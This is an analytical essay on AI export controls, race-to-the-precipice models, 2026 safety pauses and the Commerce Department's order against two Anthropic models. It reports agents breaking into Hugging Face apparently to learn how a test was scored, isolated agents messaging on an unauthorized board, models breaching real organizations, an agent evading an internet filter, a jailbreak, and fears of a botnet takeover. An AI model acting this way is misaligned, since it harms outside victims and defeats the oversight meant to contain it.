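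The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders advance warning. If open-weight models are seven months behind, defenders have seven months to study what the best closed models can do before anyone can do it without safeguards. An export control that added three months would give them ten months for each new capability, for as long as the longer lag lasted. That extra warning could be quite valuable, provided that defenders have access to the closed models and use the time.

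Cybersecurity defenders can do a lot in a few months. A software company can use the best closed model to find and fix flaws before criminals with a weaker model find them. Its customers then have to install the fixes, which some do slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

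Delaying open-weight models also delays defenders' access to them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks that is overstated. Delangue has a business interest in open models, but his example is real, and defenders without access to the strongest closed models may have nothing better than an open one.

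A few extra months would help less against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. Much of this would require laws, which governments rarely pass and enforce within three months, so the delay would help more if they had already started.

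Some biological models need few chips to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, which one H100 could do in 28 hours at full rated speed. No plausible limit on chip sales would stop a laboratory from training a model of that size. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a large part in making a weapon.

### Whether running agents matters more than training

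Chip controls do less to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI, because they delay later developers of a dangerous model but not the first.

Once a model with dangerous capabilities exists, the number of chips available to run it may matter more than the number available to train another. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. If each copy needs eight chips, a cluster of 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once, or more if copies share chips. If the model is good at AI research, it could then find better algorithms without another huge training run.

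The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have said their models are already speeding up their research. If this continues, the country with more chips could use more AI systems as researchers and improve its algorithms faster. Suppose American developers made their algorithms six times as efficient each year and kept their methods secret, Chinese developers made theirs three times as efficient, and compute grew equally fast in both countries. Each year of American progress would then add about three months to China's lag.

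That would strengthen the argument that export controls help maintain a US lead, but not the argument that they prevent people from losing control of AI, because the fastest and least predictable progress would happen in American data centers, where chips are plentiful.

A chip shortage on the present scale wouldn't rule out a serious AI accident in China. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent used eight chips, 700 agents would need 5,600, a tiny fraction of any estimate of China's supply. The attack was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI's models were more capable than any Chinese model of the time. But a Chinese developer with an equally capable model would have more than enough chips to run it on that scale.

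The number of copies an escaped AI could run would depend on how many chips it could reach worldwide. Export controls mostly change where chips go. Nvidia says other customers are already waiting for any chips that Chinese companies can't use, so for now the controls do little to reduce the number of copies. They could still reduce the danger if the chips went to companies that monitored their agents better and could switch them off faster.

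The November 2026 rule on remote access still allows small, unconnected clusters, which would be well suited to running thousands of separate agents. A government worried mainly about runaway agents would have to watch those clusters too.

Limiting the number of capable developers could still help if the leading developers decided to stop. Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for developers to pause together when a model proves too dangerous, and think it would probably work only while few developers could build such a model. On current measurements, American developers could pause for perhaps four to eight months before a Chinese developer caught up, and export controls account for only part of that time.

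## Whether the leading developers use a lead for safety

A lead of several months over China lowers the risk of a catastrophe only if the developers who have it use part of it for safety. They may prefer to use it for something else, or pressure from competitors may prevent them from using it for safety.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, and works out how careful the leading team can be and still win. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

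A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

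- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and finish first. Its AI then works with that probability, so this option is worth almost s − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. A leader that wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race therefore chooses:

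leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

This is also the formula in the paper.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 percent |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 percent |

In the first row, both options are worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so the leader is as safe as it can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Chip controls that doubled the lead would cut the chance of disaster to 20 percent. If they also doubled the enmity, as people who think the controls raise hostility might expect, the chance would go back to 60 percent.

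The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety, because it would lose everything in a disaster and gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. A real company that is well ahead gains customers and investors, so it may want to keep most of its lead. The formula is therefore a better guide to how careful a leader can be without losing the race than to how careful it will be.

The model also treats American and Chinese rivals alike, because it assumes that all teams feel the same enmity toward one another. In the model, adding teams makes the race worse when everyone's capabilities are public. If capabilities are spread at random over some range, the leader's average lead is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

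The derivation still works if each rival has its own level of enmity. The rival that limits the leader's safety level is then the one for which the leader's lead divided by the rival's enmity is smallest. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.2, which would allow a safety level of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1, which would allow only 0.3. The Chinese rival sets the limit, although it is further behind, because it minds losing much more. Controls that put it 0.5 behind would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.5. Pushing it back further would not raise that level any more, because the American rival would then set the limit.

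### What later models add

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone would be better off with more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for a team's average payoff before the team knows its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, that payoff is 0.75 times the winner's average safety. Raising average safety from 0.4 to 1 would raise each team's payoff from 0.3 to 0.75, so both would gain from an agreement to be careful if each could trust the other to keep it.

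Other models differ mainly in who a disaster harms. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risk of disaster themselves, which fits a product failure better than a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster harms everyone, yet the players race no matter how large it would be. The paper argues that a country that sees coming second as an unlimited loss will rationally give up its safeguards.

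*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high, constant racing can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and holding back are stable, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

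In one of the paper's examples of this middle range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows down. The leader's expected profits are only 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start. Slowing down provides a period of safety, but a firm that cares only about profit will still refuse to accept that loss.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more the further ahead it is, so a longer lead doesn't necessarily make it more careful. When it does hold back, it waits while the follower catches up, and it has less reason to wait if the follower slows down. Chip controls slow the follower, so they might make the leader in this model less cautious, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model they make it more cautious. Which model fits better depends on how much a company values staying ahead for its own sake.

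The two models also give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden AI models make restraint harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what they learn later. Real companies often change their plans, so the newer result seems the better guide. It is also more worrying, because racing tends to make developers more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

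### Why American companies paused in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Anthropic used to promise in the policy that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

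This gives the argument from lead some support, since a company that is well ahead can no longer cite competition as a reason not to pause, but the competitor can be American. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. On those figures, OpenAI is the company most likely to keep Anthropic from pausing, and export controls don't slow OpenAI.

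Both companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year:

| 2026 | What the company did | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until August 28 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models, and the attack on Hugging Face |
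| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around an internet filter during training |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January | Higher safety standards, with no incident, according to Amodei |

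OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. METR reported that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations since April during badly configured tests. In one case, its Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

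Incidents best explain the pauses in August and the September pause in training, although news outlets linked the September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

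The lead over China can't explain the timing of the pauses, because American developers already had a lead in the first half of the year, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The lead may have made the companies more willing to stop once something had gone wrong, since two weeks is a small part of it. But two weeks is a larger part of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so their rivalry may help explain why the pauses were short. Both companies also held back work in August, which put each at less of a disadvantage, although this doesn't show that they coordinated.

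Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is harder to explain by competition, because a company thinking only of its American rivals would have wanted to release the model. But customers don't want a model that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait whether or not it had a lead.

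Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence so far that a developer might use a lead for safety. Amodei said no incident prompted it, and Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The six-week delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China that he claims, and a much larger part of a two- or three-month lead over OpenAI. However, some of the work helps Anthropic keep its lead, such as building restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for care is valuable.

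The case that companies use a lead for safety would be stronger if they paused for longer when they were further ahead of China and for less time when a Chinese model came close. There have been only a handful of pauses in four months, most of them after accidents, so they can't establish whether companies do this.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, Amodei (2026) had called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that drew more public support from his rivals than any earlier proposal of this kind. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

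Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second may need a change in the law, since competitors that agree to slow down can violate antitrust rules. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, behave badly in ways that researchers can study.

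NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants the United States to refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop unauthorized distillation, so that democracies keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds chip-making equipment to the list and notes his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

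*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that this asks America to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. America can do both if controls slow China more than American developers slow themselves. The article's better objection comes from a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But the capability gap is one of the model's inputs, so a chip shortage could still affect how long the leader can safely wait.

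The heads of the other leading companies mostly agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" there and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" (Singh 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. He lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company would sell fewer chips to a slower industry, as the dissenter, although Huang spoke two days before the essay came out.

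President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins at AI wins. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. A lead gives the government room to require caution, but a president can just as easily treat protecting that lead as a reason not to slow down.

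Critics also doubt that the companies will slow down much on their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself. Two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, had recently left the company, warning of a race to superintelligence, and Benton said the companies were "underinvesting in safety".

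In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants Washington to talk to China about safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reports that Amodei thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

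The first concrete limit on speed was a short one, a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and a first step, and 84 days would be a substantial part of a 6-month lead. But Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, and nothing the companies have promised comes close to that.

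The evaluators have also had less access than the companies first promised. Thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI both gave them some access, but not the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this makes it harder for each company to check what its rival has built but not released, and so to trust that rival to hold back.

### The risk that export controls leave at home

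Export controls do not slow American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can buy as many chips as they can pay for and power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the three other organizations were American-made, so no chip export license would have applied to them.

The known break-ins don't prove that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. American developers had the most capable agents, and METR and the companies published accounts of what went wrong. A Chinese company might have had a similar accident and said nothing about it.

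### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

Keeping an American company in the lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if that company is more careful than the Chinese developer that would otherwise lead. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how much more careful it is, which is hard to measure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American leader has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese leader has a 12 percent chance. If export controls raise the chance that an American company leads from 80 to 95 percent, the overall risk falls only from 10.4 to 10.1 percent. If the Chinese leader's chance of causing a catastrophe were 30 percent, the overall risk would fall from 14 to 11 percent.

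The clearest difference is that leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs on their own servers. OpenAI has also published the weights of a weaker model, so the difference is in how capable the published models are. That difference matters a great deal for misuse, but it matters less for loss of control than how a company trains and monitors its agents before release.

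Anthropic also claims that Chinese models lack safeguards because of distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who collects a model's answers about programming doesn't automatically collect its refusals to help with a weapon. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and a developer can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro has some, though they are weak.

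Chinese developers also have to pass a government review before releasing a model. American federal law had no equivalent in late 2026, and Amodei was still asking for one. The Chinese reviews are mostly about political content, but officials could use their existing power to block releases against other dangers.

A developer's nationality is only a rough guide to how cautious it is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Anthropic changed its policy on pausing within a year, and a Chinese company could change its policy just as fast.

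The controls may also affect how careful Chinese developers are. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a game have much less to lose than a company or a government, so the result is only suggestive. But if falling further behind raised the Chinese developer's risk from 12 to 18 percent in the first example above, the overall risk would be 10.4 percent again, and the larger American lead would not have reduced it. Cutting the American leader's risk from 10 to 7 percent, with no change in who was likely to lead, would lower the overall risk to 8 percent.

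## Whether export law can restrict the models themselves

Chip controls do not restrict what American developers do with models they have already trained. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used the same export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. If officials can restrict a model whenever it looks dangerous, export law could slow the leading developers as well as those behind them.

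### Weights, access and answers

If BIS licenses a set of model weights to the wrong buyer, that buyer and everyone who gets a copy from it can make as many more copies as they like, which they could not do with a chip. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

Most people who use a closed model never receive its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, therefore separates three things an export control might cover: the weights, the dangerous information in some of the answers, and any use of the running model. He thinks the weights fit export law best. But a control on weights doesn't affect ordinary customers, and it is far from clear that letting them use a model counts as an export.

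### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried the easier legal route first. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, it added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to its control list. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS didn't think any model qualified yet. BIS saw some risk that weights would be stolen even in allied countries with good export controls.

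An exporter would have needed a license to export the weights to any country, with a presumption of denial outside a group of allies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). A new foreign direct product rule extended this to weights trained abroad on chips subject to US law. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had a large exception, which let them export closed weights anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then handing over the weights, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

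Mondaq lists three kinds of weights that the control left out:

- weights that a developer had published, however much compute went into them;
- closed models that someone made from published weights by adding no more than 10^25 operations of training, or 10 percent of the training operations if that was more;
- closed models trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model.

The last exemption would have let a foreign company loosen an American control. If a Chinese developer had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer operations would have become exempt.

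Training compute is also a rough measure of danger. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, the control would have covered xAI's Grok 4 but missed OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. The control exempted published weights, so an American company that could not send its best model to a customer in China could have posted the weights publicly, and that customer could have downloaded them.

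According to the Government Accountability Office, companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, without effect, until BIS removed it in November 2026.

### The letter of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners who use it to defend computer systems.

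| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person's access; Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sued the government |
| June 26 | The department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdrew the license requirement |
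| July 1 | Fable 5 came back worldwide |

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled them for everyone.

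An administration official told Axios that another company had found a way around the models' safeguards (a jailbreak), and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to hold the models back. The official said the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses, according to Axios' *Scoop*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. In the letter, Lutnick instead cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

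In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known software flaws. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock the model's hacking skills in general. Anthropic did not expect any developer's safeguards to be perfect, and it warned that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

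The finding had come from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with compute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when the company tested them. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the shutdown did not keep that particular ability from anyone. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong reason to play down the finding, whereas Amazon reported the problem despite having money at stake in Anthropic's success.

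Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The June 30 letter then lifted the requirement for both models, although *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring it back.

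In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

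### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the Commerce Department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the EAR, BIS can tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries.

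Neither ground fits the letter very well. The military-intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter also covered people from other countries, such as Canadians, with no link to intelligence work. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The new element was a worldwide ban on access to something that export law had not restricted before.

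The letter also depended on a broad idea of what an export is. A foreign employee in San Francisco receives nothing abroad, so the department relied on the doctrine of deemed exports, under which a company that releases controlled technology to an Indian citizen working in California has exported it to India. People on work visas count as foreign persons, but permanent residents don't. The doctrine applies fairly naturally to an engineer who handles the weights, but whether it applies to a customer who types a question depends on whether an answer "releases" the model.

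Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is not. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, although a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. Anthropic's customers see even less, because the weights and code never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and that those opinions were still on BIS's website.

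The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a rival can do this with enough of Fable's answers, the answers do reveal something of the model, and more easily than object code reveals source code. Rozenshtein suggests another reply, that a single answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. He considers the legal basis plausible, at least on its face. That theory would justify blocking particular answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

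The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS did not yet have power over remote access. WilmerHale raises the same doubt about BIS's authority for the November rule on rented chips.

A court might have settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel it. The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion filed the suit, which left a judge little to cancel. The government therefore did not have to defend its legal theory and can use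 it again.

### How well the letter worked as a brake

The government acted three days after the release, and two models went offline the same evening. New legislation would have taken months, and an ordinary regulation at least weeks. Shutting down a closed model after release can still work, because the developer holds the only copies of the weights and every customer loses access at once.

The government could act quickly partly because it had to prove so little, at least at the start. The letter gave no details of the danger, and nobody outside the government could tell how bad a jailbreak had to be before the department would act. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what technical tests he had relied on, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when access could resume.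 They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control, and if not, what allowed it to skip those steps.

A low standard of proof makes some sense when the danger is a catastrophe, because a government that waits for proof that a model can help shut down a power grid may not get it until a grid has been shut down. But a low standard also makes it easy to punish a company for other reasons, and Anthropic had been in a public fight with the Pentagon since it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the letter as vindicating his decision to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar skills. Perhaps the security concern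 was genuine all the same, but restrictions that look political will make companies less willing to report problems to the government. An investor reported this jailbreak to the government before Anthropic learned of it, and other companies may now hesitate to do the same.

The letter was also poorly targeted. It restricted the models by nationality, but the problem was a way around the safeguards, which works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept both models running for more than 300 million Americans with the suspected flaw still in place. The order was as protective as it was only because the company couldn't separate Americans from foreigners.

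The order did not protect anyone from what a developer does with its own model in the United States. Anthropic's American employees could have kept training, testing and running both models. A similar order would not have stopped the July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because an American company was running its own system. The risk of losing control of an AI begins inside the developer, often before any customer has seen the model, so restricting foreign customers does very little to reduce it.

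The harm to safety work is easier to see. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use either model, and Rozenshtein points out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw. The June 26 exemption restored their access only to Mythos 5, but the jailbreak was in Fable 5. BIS had foreseen this problem in its 2025 control on weights, which waived the license requirement for some deemed exports.

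Outside testers were in the same position. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and it would have needed a license to continue because it is a foreign government body. Nobody has reported what it was working on in those weeks, so the loss may have been small. But the American government wanted to know whether the safeguards worked, and its letter shut out one of the few organizations with the skill and experience to find out.

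Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, which was meant to help them find flaws before attackers do. The first group in the United States got it back after two weeks, but partners in other countries waited longer. In July, access was still limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, so two weeks is a noticeable part of the time defenders have.

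### What the threat of a letter can do

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department doesn't seem to have sent another developer a letter like this. It doesn't publish such letters, but a shutdown on the same scale would be hard to hide. The nearest thing is a clause in the November rule on remote access that lets BIS tell individual companies they need a license for chips going to particular data centers, but that clause restricts hardware, not models.

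The government may not need to send a second letter to get companies to restrict their models. Together, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) and Mayer Brown report that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26 because the government had asked it to. The government made this request without issuing an order. But Anthropic had turned down a similar request earlier that month, and OpenAI had seen what followed. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a strong reason to avoid having their best product blocked.

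This informal pressure is arguably the letter's most important effect on catastrophic risk. It gives government testers access to a model before release, when testing is most useful, without a long dispute over what counts as an export. But it depends entirely on who is in office and how they feel about the company. An executive order of June 2 had made such testing voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system, so nothing obliges a later administration to examine any model.

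Some members of Congress want to give the government direct power over models instead. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). That power would cover a developer's own use of its model, which export law does not. But if the government has to wait for a catastrophe, it would act too late to prevent it. In an essay published days before the June letter arrived, Amodei proposed something in between, which would let the government block a model when outside testers find its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic therefore does not seem to oppose such a power in principle, and it complained that the June letter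 had none of these protections.

### Weights that anyone can download

Export law is weakest for models with published weights, which are also the most likely to be misused. Once the weights are public, no company can suspend anyone's access, and there is no exporter left to license. BIS excludes published software and technology from the EAR, and it kept that exclusion for weights in 2025.

BIS wrote the exclusion into its own regulations, so it could probably remove it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the president's emergency sanctions powers come with a statutory ban on restricting "informational materials", but the export rules have no equivalent. The obstacle would be the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which is the main reason such exclusions exist.

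The closest precedent is the regulation of encryption software, which the United States used to treat much like a weapon. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that the government violated the First Amendment by requiring a mathematician to get a license before publishing his encryption code. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before they did. A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

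Model weights may get less protection as speech than source code does. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, so a judge might see weights as a machine rather than speech. However, researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and much safety research outside the big companies depends on them. The government can restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. A rule that covered only models with, say, a proven ability to design pathogens would stand a much better chance in court than one that covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

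Even if the government won in court, it would control only American developers, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The 2025 rule's foreign direct product provision could in principle have applied to a Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips if BIS had not exempted published weights. BIS could then have punished the developer, for example by putting it on the Entity List, but it could not have recalled the model.

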